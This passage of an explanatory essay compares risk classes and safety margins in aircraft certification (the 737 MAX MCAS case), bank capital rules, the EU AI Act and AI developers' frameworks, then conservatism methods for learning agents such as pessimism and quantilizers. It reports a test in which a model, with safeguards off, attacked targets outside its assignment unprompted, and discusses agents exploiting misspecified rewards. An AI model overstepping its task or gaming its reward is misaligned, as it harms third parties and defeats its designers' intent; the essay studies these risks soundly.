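The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, began attaching numbers to equipment failures in 1982. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes an accepted way for manufacturers to show that their designs comply. Engineers first list what each system does and what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing, considering the phase of flight, the weather and what the pilots would have to do. They then assign each failure condition to a class, which limits how often that condition may occur.

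| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, a heavier workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

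The FAA sets no probability limit for failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen. For minor failures, manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice is good enough.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the limit of one in a billion comes from. The goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. If an aircraft instead had 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, it would have a fatal accident about once in a million hours.

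The class also determines which designs are acceptable. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. One such sensor is enough if a false reading would cause a major failure, but it fails 10,000 times too often if the result would be catastrophic. Even a far more reliable sensor would then need a second one, because engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, whatever its calculated probability, and must ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic.

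With two independent sensors, the chance that both give false readings in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is below the limit. But the FAA counts the failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two sensors that could freeze in the same icy cloud would not satisfy the rule.

A backup can also fail unnoticed and stay broken for months. To limit this, the FAA accepts a design in which the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1 in 1,000. If a backup sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a person or an automatic test has to check it at least every 100 hours.

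Probabilities are much less useful for software, which doesn't wear out and fails because of mistakes in its design. Testing also can't prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The FAA therefore requires a more rigorous development process when a possible failure would be more severe. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, developers must meet 71 objectives if a fault could contribute to a catastrophic failure, 69 for a hazardous one, 62 for a major one and 26 for a minor one.

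These totals don't capture the full difference between classes, because the content of the tests changes too. For software whose failure would be major, tests must run every statement at least once. In the catastrophic class, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A developer who moves a function down a class avoids much of this work but may miss an error that stricter tests would have found.

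The guidance treats pilots differently from sensors because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If pilots can recognise a failure and correct it without an excessive workload, engineers may assume they will do so successfully. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody responded can therefore be classified as major. Boeing relied on such an assumption when it classified a new function on the 737 MAX.

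### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose further up when it was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop it with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

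*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that reproduced how MCAS would move the stabiliser. It concluded that pilots would notice the movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing classified the failure as major for normal flight.

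Boeing's simulation left out the false sensor reading that caused the failure. Such a reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Because Boeing simulated none of these warnings, it tested whether pilots could deal with a moving stabiliser, but not whether they would recognise one among several apparently unrelated warnings.

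MCAS also changed during development. Boeing designed it for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser further. After a change in March 2016, pilots evaluated it in the simulator again, and Boeing left it in the same class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, says MCAS went from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. According to Levin, who covered the panel's findings for Bloomberg, the certification analysis understated the strength of the nose-down commands seen in the accidents by more than 25 per cent.

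The major class also required less analysis. According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, only hazardous and catastrophic failures required two of the more rigorous methods. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what its failure would do. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work back to the faults that could cause it. A fault tree for an unwanted nose-down command would have led directly to the single sensor, so classifying the failure as major made Boeing less likely to discover that the classification was wrong.

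On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The flight data suggest that the crew followed the procedure and switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They apparently switched the trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

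One crew did survive the failure. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reports in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the same Lion Air aircraft had a false reading of the same size on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements the captain switched off the electric trim, and the crew flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker vibrating for about 96 minutes. A crew could therefore control the failure, as Boeing had assumed, but the major class depended on nearly every crew doing so promptly. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions, and the Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirlineRatings, called those assumptions inconsistent with that class.

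Boeing had assigned the class itself. Manufacturers and their suppliers carry out safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. The FAA had also delegated part of this oversight to Boeing, and AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the international panel concluded it had delegated too much. The panel also warned that as systems become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every applicable regulation and still be unsafe.

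In its review of the repaired aircraft, the FAA (2020) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue, ahead of MCAS's repeated commands and its power to move the stabiliser. The new software compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree too much, and activates only once for each high reading. The 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning, and to consider what happens if they respond badly or not at all. Engineers still have to judge how pilots will behave before choosing a class.

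### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators went further and let the largest banks calculate their own requirements. A bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, is a margin against bad loans because it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under Basel I, an international standard agreed in 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few classes with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100 per cent. Banks needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total. A €1 million loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent and required €80,000 of capital, whether the company was sound or close to bankruptcy.

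A riskier loan earned more interest than a safer one in the same class and needed no extra capital, so banks had a reason to prefer it. The second agreement, Basel II, was meant to correct this. From 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula set by regulators turned that probability into a risk weight. The bank could then hold less capital against a loan to a company if its model gave that company a low probability of default.

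In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the new approach in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted it, mostly large banks that made about half of all the loans. Large banks lend to different companies than other banks do, so simply comparing the two groups would prove little. But regulators had to approve the models for one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed weights. Banks reported default probabilities for both.

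Suppose a machine manufacturer borrows from two of these banks, and each estimates the chance that the company will default within a year. One bank has already moved the loan to its own models, so a low estimate reduces its capital requirement, while the other is waiting for approval and its estimate has no effect on capital. The two estimates should be about the same, but for the same company in the same year, banks reported probabilities that were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimate affected their capital. At a typical default probability, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

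The loans under the banks' own models were no safer than the rest. Between 2008 and 2012, their average reported default probability was 1.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the other loans, but their actual default rates were 2.1 to 3.0 per cent a year, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 per cent. Banks also charged higher average interest on them, 8.8 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent, so loan officers seem to have known about the risk. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under their models, an increase of 76 per cent.

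The financial crisis can't easily explain the gap. Models based on past data do underestimate defaults in a recession, but estimates for the loans under fixed weights were not too low, and the gap continued through the recovery. The gap was also larger where banks had more to gain from a low estimate. This was true for companies with low default probabilities, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital, and for banks short of capital. The gap was smaller for the few companies with an outside credit rating that a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate.

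Banks can underestimate risk without committing fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to its own models, its estimate of the loan's risk did not suddenly fall. The underestimation was worse for loans granted in the year after the reform than for those granted in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who knows something unfavourable about a borrower has less reason to record it if doing so makes the loan more expensive for the bank.

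The models that regulators approved were better at telling which borrowers would default than the models still waiting for approval, but their estimates of default risk were too low overall. In the earlier example of calm and rough building sites, estimates were as likely to be too high as too low. The German estimates erred mainly in the direction that saved the banks money, and a better model does not correct that by itself.

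Behn and colleagues don't claim that the reform did more harm than good. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, which may have had benefits the study doesn't measure. But the extra lending was based partly on thinner margins than regulators had intended.

### One ratio for every asset

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, wanted regulators to rely much less on risk weights. In the 2012 conference paper *The Dog and the Frisbee*, he and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued that regulators should prefer simple rules, like the one people use to catch a frisbee. People don't calculate the frisbee's path but run so that the angle of their gaze stays roughly constant. Financial crises are rare, so there is little data on them, and a model with thousands of parameters can fit past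 losses very well but predict the next crisis badly.

Haldane and Madouros preferred a leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets without weighting the assets by risk. Some countries had used one before 1988, according to the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*. In Haldane and Madouros's comparison of about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis, the leverage ratio helped distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not.

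This supports a simple rule, but less strongly than it first appears, because the comparison covers only one crisis. Most of these banks also had no legal minimum for their leverage ratio at the time, so they had little reason to manipulate it. By Goodhart's law, the ratio might predict failure less well once regulators enforce a minimum.

The main objection to a flat capital ratio is that it rewards banks for holding riskier assets, as the broad classes of Basel I did. Suppose a safe loan of €100 has a risk weight of 20 per cent and is expected to earn €0.50 a year. A risky loan of the same size has a weight of 100 per cent and is expected to earn €1. Under a flat ratio, the bank must hold the same capital against each, so the risky loan earns twice as much per euro of capital. Under risk weights, the safe loan needs only a fifth as much capital, so it earns two and a half times as much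 per euro of capital as the risky one.

| Rule | Capital for safe loan | Return | Capital for risky loan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weights, at 8% | €1.60 | 31% | €8.00 | 12.5% |
| Flat ratio of 3% | €3.00 | 17% | €3.00 | 33% |

The bank's owners earn more on the safe loan when risk weights are accurate, but a flat ratio lets them earn twice as much on the risky loan as on the safe one. A higher flat ratio would give the bank more capital to absorb losses, but the owners would still earn more on the risky loan.

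If both rules apply, the bank must meet the higher of the two capital requirements, each calculated across all its loans. With the figures above, risk weights require more capital when safe loans make up less than about 78 per cent of the total. Above that share, the leverage ratio requires more, and the bank can replace some safe loans with risky ones without adding capital. The leverage ratio is therefore least harmful as a backstop that sets the requirement for only a few banks. It then limits the damage when a model is badly wrong, while risk weights still make risky loans more expensive for most banks.

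Regulators have taken roughly this approach. Basel III included a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane* reports that Haldane wanted a higher ratio but declined to name a number. He also suggested setting a floor under the results of banks' models. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, adopted such a floor in 2017. A bank must now use a risk-weighted total of at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

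The EU is phasing in the floor, which is 55 per cent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets by the standard weights and €60 billion by its own models. The 2026 floor doesn't affect this bank, so it needs €4.8 billion of capital, but at 72.5 per cent it will need €5.8 billion. Britain plans to introduce its version in January 2027.

American regulators, by contrast, loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks from April 2026. They made the same objection to a flat ratio, arguing that it had discouraged banks from holding and trading US government bonds, which are very safe but count as much as any other asset.

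### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm. The next class, high-risk, covers AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Another class has only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. Most other systems have few duties or none.

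The duties depend on the listed purpose rather than on an estimate of the harm in each case. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether a firm hires ten people a year or ten thousand. Very similar software that ranks customers for sales calls is usually not high-risk.

Several of the dates changed in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

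| Class | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk: listed uses | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

The Act exempts a system on the list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption never covers programs that build profiles of individual people, so one that scores applicants on their personal qualities stays high-risk.

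The provider decides first whether the exception applies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it must write down its reasons before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database and give its assessment to the authorities if they ask. National authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it chose the lower class to avoid its duties. But they have to find the misclassified system first, and a provider saves most of the cost of compliance by deciding that its system is harmless.

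Providers have an incentive similar to the German banks', but mistakes may be harder to detect. Supervisors could compare a bank's estimates with the number of borrowers who defaulted. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never find out, and nobody regularly counts such cases. But a written assessment that names the provider gives the authorities something to check. It isn't yet known how well this works, because the duties that providers might want to avoid don't apply until December 2027.

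For general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, the Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers commonly estimate the operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens takes slightly more than 10²⁵.

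The two models would probably be almost equally dangerous, but their developers have different duties. All developers of general-purpose models must meet some documentation requirements, with certain exceptions for open models. Developers of models above the threshold must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

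Developers have less room for interpretation here, because computing use leaves records and can be calculated without forecasting harm. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the computing threshold or it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides and can also designate models below the threshold. Computing use is only a rough proxy for danger, however. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took far more computation, so the Commission may have to change the threshold or designate models one by one.

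### Thresholds that AI developers assess themselves

Some AI developers have also written their own risk classes, based on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

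OpenAI first treated a new model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers.

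The classification affected the release. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI also tightened its controls before it was certain of the class. Boeing, by contrast, gave MCAS the milder class before testing how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading.

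OpenAI put its own product in the strictest class, which doesn't fit the pattern of the German banks. A company may do this because it fears an accident or expects outsiders to discover the capability anyway, and a high rating also advertises how capable the model is. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged whether Astra met it and decided which safeguards were enough. Banks at least needed a supervisor's approval before they could use their own models to reduce their capital.

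Outside evidence appeared after the release, when The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software they depended on, without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are a reason to take the higher class seriously, but they do not show whether the public version's safeguards are sufficient.

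A developer can also change the duties attached to a class, whereas Boeing and the German banks could only influence the class itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

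## What would correspond to a safety factor in a learning agent?

The duties in the EU's AI Act and the levels in OpenAI's framework apply to a whole model or system. But an agent makes many decisions, most of them harmless and a few dangerous, so a safety factor inside the agent would have to affect individual decisions. Researchers have proposed several counterparts to the safety factor, which differ in what they hold fixed.

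### Worst-case ratios and differences

Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) argues that this isn't enough when errors can seriously harm people. The average covers only the conditions in the training data, and a model that diagnoses patients may do much worse in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its data. The paper borrows the safety factor and the safety margin from engineering to deal with such unknown conditions. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extends the argument to robots, loan decisions and online services.

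Let R be a model's risk, or expected harm, under some set of conditions. Let R* be the lowest risk any model could have if its developer knew those conditions in advance. The safety factor corresponds to the largest value of R / R* across all conditions the developer considers possible, and the safety margin corresponds to the largest value of R − R* across the same conditions. The developer then looks for a model that minimizes one of these two values.

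The choice between them can change which model ranks best. Suppose the best possible error rate is 1 per cent in one hospital and 10 per cent in another, where the cases are harder.

| Model | Error in first hospital | Error in second hospital | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 2.0 | 2 points |
| B | 1.5% | 14% | 1.5 | 4 points |

A developer who looks at ratios would choose model B, and one who looks at differences would choose model A.

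This ratio corresponds only loosely to a safety factor. An engineer wants a large ratio of resistance to load, while this developer wants a ratio close to 1. The developer's ratio also measures the harm caused by not knowing the conditions, not how far the model is from failure. A model with a perfect ratio of 1 in the second hospital would still misdiagnose one patient in ten. So this reserve covers lack of knowledge, but it doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

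Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest a fixed factor for fairness: the risk of harm to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. In an earlier paper, Varshney gives a rough version of risk classes, calling for safety measures in consequential uses, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, but not in trivial ones, such as choosing how much to compress a video. These proposals all apply to the model as a whole.

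### Four conservatism parameters

An agent needs a rule for choosing its actions, and the table lists four ways to build caution into that rule. In the table, a state is the situation the agent is in, and a trusted policy is a way of acting that the designers consider acceptable, such as the recorded steering of human drivers.

| Rule | Number the designer fixes | What varies with the state |
|---|---|---|
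| Maximise reward − λ × impact | λ, the price of a unit of impact | The impact of each action |
| Maximise reward − η × divergence from a trusted policy | η, the price of departing from that policy | How often the trusted policy takes each action |
| Sample from the best fraction q of the trusted policy's actions | q | Which actions make up that fraction |
| Maximise value estimate − k × estimated error | k, the pessimism coefficient | The size of the estimated error |

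None of these rules is completely uniform, because each multiplies or filters something that depends on the state. But the number is the same in every state unless the designer makes it vary.

Impact measures how much an action changes the agent's surroundings apart from its task. Say a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery by a short route, where it knocks over five boxes, and 8 points by a longer route, where it knocks over none. With a penalty of λ points per box, the short route is worth 10 − 5λ, so the robot takes the longer one if λ is above 0.4. If the boxes hold glass instead of being empty, the harm is much greater but the penalty is the same. The designer would have to include fragility in the measure of impact or raise λ everywhere. The penalty also sets no upper limit on impact. With λ at 0.4, the robot would knock over 200 boxes for an extra 100 points, because the penalty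 would be only 80.

Divergence measures how differently the agent behaves from the trusted policy. Designers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the trusted policy's, then average these logarithms over the agent's own choices. Developers of chatbots often use such a penalty when they train a model on human ratings, with an earlier version of the model as the trusted policy. Under this rule, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

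trusted policy's probability × e^(reward / η)

Suppose the trusted drivers use a corridor on 1 per cent of trips and an aisle on the rest, and the robot expects 2 more points from the corridor. The robot takes the corridor about 7 per cent of the time with η at 1, 36 per cent with η at 0.5, and 97 per cent with η at 0.25. It needs a much stronger reason to do something the trusted drivers almost never do. This helps if they avoided the corridor because it was dangerous, but the penalty is the same if they avoided it because the floor was rough.

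### Pessimism and the reliability index

The pessimism coefficient comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. An agent that can explore does well to overrate unfamiliar actions, because it will try them and find out what they are worth. But an offline agent that overrates an action has no chance to correct the mistake before someone deploys it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Jin, Yang and Wang that therefore subtracts a penalty at each step of the value calculation:

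value of an action = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − penalty

The penalty is small where the records are dense and large where they are sparse.

Suppose the robot has recorded 400 trips through the aisle, with an average reward of 0.70, and only 4 through the corridor, with an average of 0.90. If the reward of a single trip has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of an average is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of trips, which is 0.025 for the aisle and 0.25 for the corridor. With k at 1, the pessimistic values are 0.675 for the aisle and 0.65 for the corridor, so the robot takes the aisle. If it had recorded 40 corridor trips with the same average, the error would be 0.08, and the robot would take the corridor with k still at 1.

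Pessimism can make the agent miss a good option, but the loss is limited. With k at 2, the plausible range is 0.65 to 0.75 for the aisle and 0.40 to 1.40 for the corridor. If the true values lie within these ranges, the robot gets at least 0.65 from the aisle and gives up at most 0.75 by avoiding the corridor. In general, the loss can't exceed the width of the best action's range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a similar example to explain why a pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the records cover well, even if they cover other policies badly.

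Design codes use almost the same arithmetic. They set the design resistance at the mean strength minus u × β standard deviations, where β is the target for the consequence class and u reflects how much of the uncertainty lies in the resistance. The agent's value estimate corresponds to the mean strength, its estimated error to the standard deviation, and k to u × β. In both cases the designer fixes the number of standard deviations, and the size of the margin then depends on the variability. The robot's margin is therefore ten times larger in the corridor than in the aisle, although nobody set the two margins separately.

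The margin k × error resembles a design code only in allowing for variability. It takes no account of the stakes, so the corridor, with its few records, would get the same margin even if no person ever walked there. To copy a design code completely, the designer would need a different k for each class of decision. With the Eurocode's targets and its fixed u of 0.8, k would be about 2.6 for the lowest class, 3.0 for the normal one and 3.4 for the highest. Moving up one class would therefore add only about 15 per cent to the margin, much as it does for buildings.

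These numbers would mean little unless the estimated error were a true standard deviation. Steelmakers can measure how much the strength of their rods varies by breaking some. An agent's estimated error often comes from how much several neural networks disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same way. If the real errors are twice the estimated ones, a k of 3 gives only the protection that a k of 1.5 should. With normally distributed errors, the chance that an action is worth less than its pessimistic value rises from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 15. Searching for the best action makes this worse, because the agent tends to find actions whose value it has overestimated.

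*A Tutorial* (2025) treats the coefficient as a single weight on the uncertainty and allows it to be 1. That value is convenient in theory, where the penalty can already include the desired level of confidence, but practitioners usually have to tune the coefficient. At the most cautious extreme, an agent can assume the worst about everything missing from its records. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic kind of pessimism is equivalent to giving every unrecorded action the lowest possible reward. The paper looks for an alternative to such penalties.

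Unlike a target reliability, the impact weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of impact, much as the flood damage D in van Dantzig's dike formula sets the loss from a flood. A designer who sets λ therefore has to accept whatever impact the agent causes when the reward outweighs the penalty. If impact measured expected damage accurately and λ converted it into reward at the right rate, the agent would weigh damage against benefits much as van Dantzig did, but for every action. Ten times the harm per unit of impact would then require ten times the λ. The divergence weight η also sets a penalty, but for unusual behavior rather than for damage.

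### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. If its designers tell it to find the most profitable action, it may find one that causes a crash.

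A quantilizer instead ranks the trusted policy's actions by expected utility. It keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the trusted policy reaches q, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the trusted policy, and as q approaches zero, it takes the best action that the trusted policy would ever take.

Discarding the other actions makes the remaining ones more likely, but never by more than a factor of 1/q. An action that a human trader takes once in a million decisions can come up at most once in 10,000 decisions if q is 0.01. Let P(a) be the trusted policy's probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) a hidden cost that the stated goal leaves out. If no cost is negative, then

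expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ P(a) × c(a) / q

The sum of P(a) × c(a) is the trusted policy's expected cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times as high, even if the designers don't know which actions are costly.

Suppose the trusted policy has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 per decision and the designers will accept up to 0.1. Their limit is 100 times the trusted policy's cost, so q must be at least 0.01. If every accident becomes ten times as harmful, the trusted policy's cost rises to 0.01 and q must be at least 0.1. After another tenfold increase, q must be 1, and the agent may only imitate the trusted policy. If accidents become any more harmful than that, the trusted policy itself exceeds the limit.

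The setting therefore changes in direct proportion to the stakes, whereas ten times the flood damage added only 0.76 m to van Dantzig's dike. The difference arises because the quantilizer's bound assumes less. Van Dantzig had an exponential curve for floods, but the quantilizer's designers know only the average hidden harm, so they must allow for all of it lying in the actions the agent ranks highest.

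Engineers would have the same problem if they knew only the average load on a structure. The table shows how strong the structure would have to be, if its strength were known exactly, to guarantee a failure chance of at most 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

| Knowledge of the load | Strength for 1 in 1,000 | Strength for 1 in 10,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 1,000 times the mean | 10,000 times the mean | 10 times |
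| Mean and standard deviation | 31.6 standard deviations above the mean | 100 above | 3.2 times |
| Exponential distribution | 6.9 times the mean | 9.2 times the mean | 1.3 times |
| Normal distribution | 3.1 standard deviations above the mean | 3.7 above | 1.2 times |

The last column compares the multiples of the mean or of the standard deviation. Engineering margins thus grow slowly, roughly logarithmically, because engineers know the tail of the distribution or are willing to assume it.

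How much performance the agent gives up depends on its options. If the estimated utilities of the trusted policy's actions follow a normal distribution, the best 1 per cent are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than imitation, and the best 10 per cent are 1.75 better. In the example, the agent loses about a third of its advantage over imitation when the stakes rise tenfold, and all of it when they rise a hundredfold.

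Misjudging the stakes also matters more here than for dikes, because doubling the trusted policy's cost doubles the required q. That cost is hard to measure when it comes from rare accidents. An accident that happens once in a million decisions and costs 1,000 units adds 0.001 to the average cost per decision. But a record of 100,000 decisions has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such accident, so designers who relied on it would probably see no reason for caution.

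Designers who know the risks of each location well could vary q by location. If the robot's trusted drivers have a hidden cost of 0.0001 per decision in the aisle and 0.01 in the corridor, a limit of 0.1 requires a q of 0.001 in the aisle and 0.1 in the corridor. A uniform q would have to be 0.1, which, with normally distributed utilities, would cut the robot's advantage over imitation in the aisle from 3.4 to 1.75 standard deviations.

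### When the bound fails

The guarantee depends on the hidden costs never being negative, so that actions can't be secretly better than they look. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens otherwise. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to b, and the trusted policy has an average hidden loss of L, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss can be as high as

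(L + (1 − q) × b) / q

With L at 0.001 and q at 0.01, the limit is 0.1 if hidden benefits are impossible, but it rises to 1.09 if b is just 0.01. It rises because the trusted policy's average may combine large losses with many small benefits that nearly cancel them out, and the quantilizer may discard the actions with the benefits.

Carey shows that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure optimisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, never something in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. The quantilizer is the best choice when things can go much worse than expected but not much better.

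The bound also applies to one choice at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent with q at 0.1 makes three choices in a row, an accident that requires three unusual steps can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy. Designers can keep the factor at 10 by having the agent rank whole plans instead of single steps. But they then need a trusted policy for whole plans, and good examples of month-long plans are harder to collect than good examples of single steps.

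A divergence penalty doesn't give this kind of protection, because it limits an average rather than each action. Suppose an agent copies the trusted policy 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes an action that the trusted policy would take once in a billion decisions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.15, yet the action has become 10 million times as likely. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 can have a divergence of up to 4.6, but it never makes an action more than 100 times as likely. If the rare action is catastrophic, the first agent is far more dangerous than the quantilizer, even though its divergence can be much smaller.

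Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to leave a valley by reaching a finish line, but its reward depended only on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the designer wanted a high score achieved without the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task.

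In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than an agent trained to maximise the stated reward, which exploited that reward and did badly at the real task. On the one-legged robot, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger q barely improved on it. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. A real quantilizer has to learn the trusted policy from a limited set of examples and copies it imperfectly, so the guarantee may not hold in practice.

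### Counting the mistakes an agent can afford

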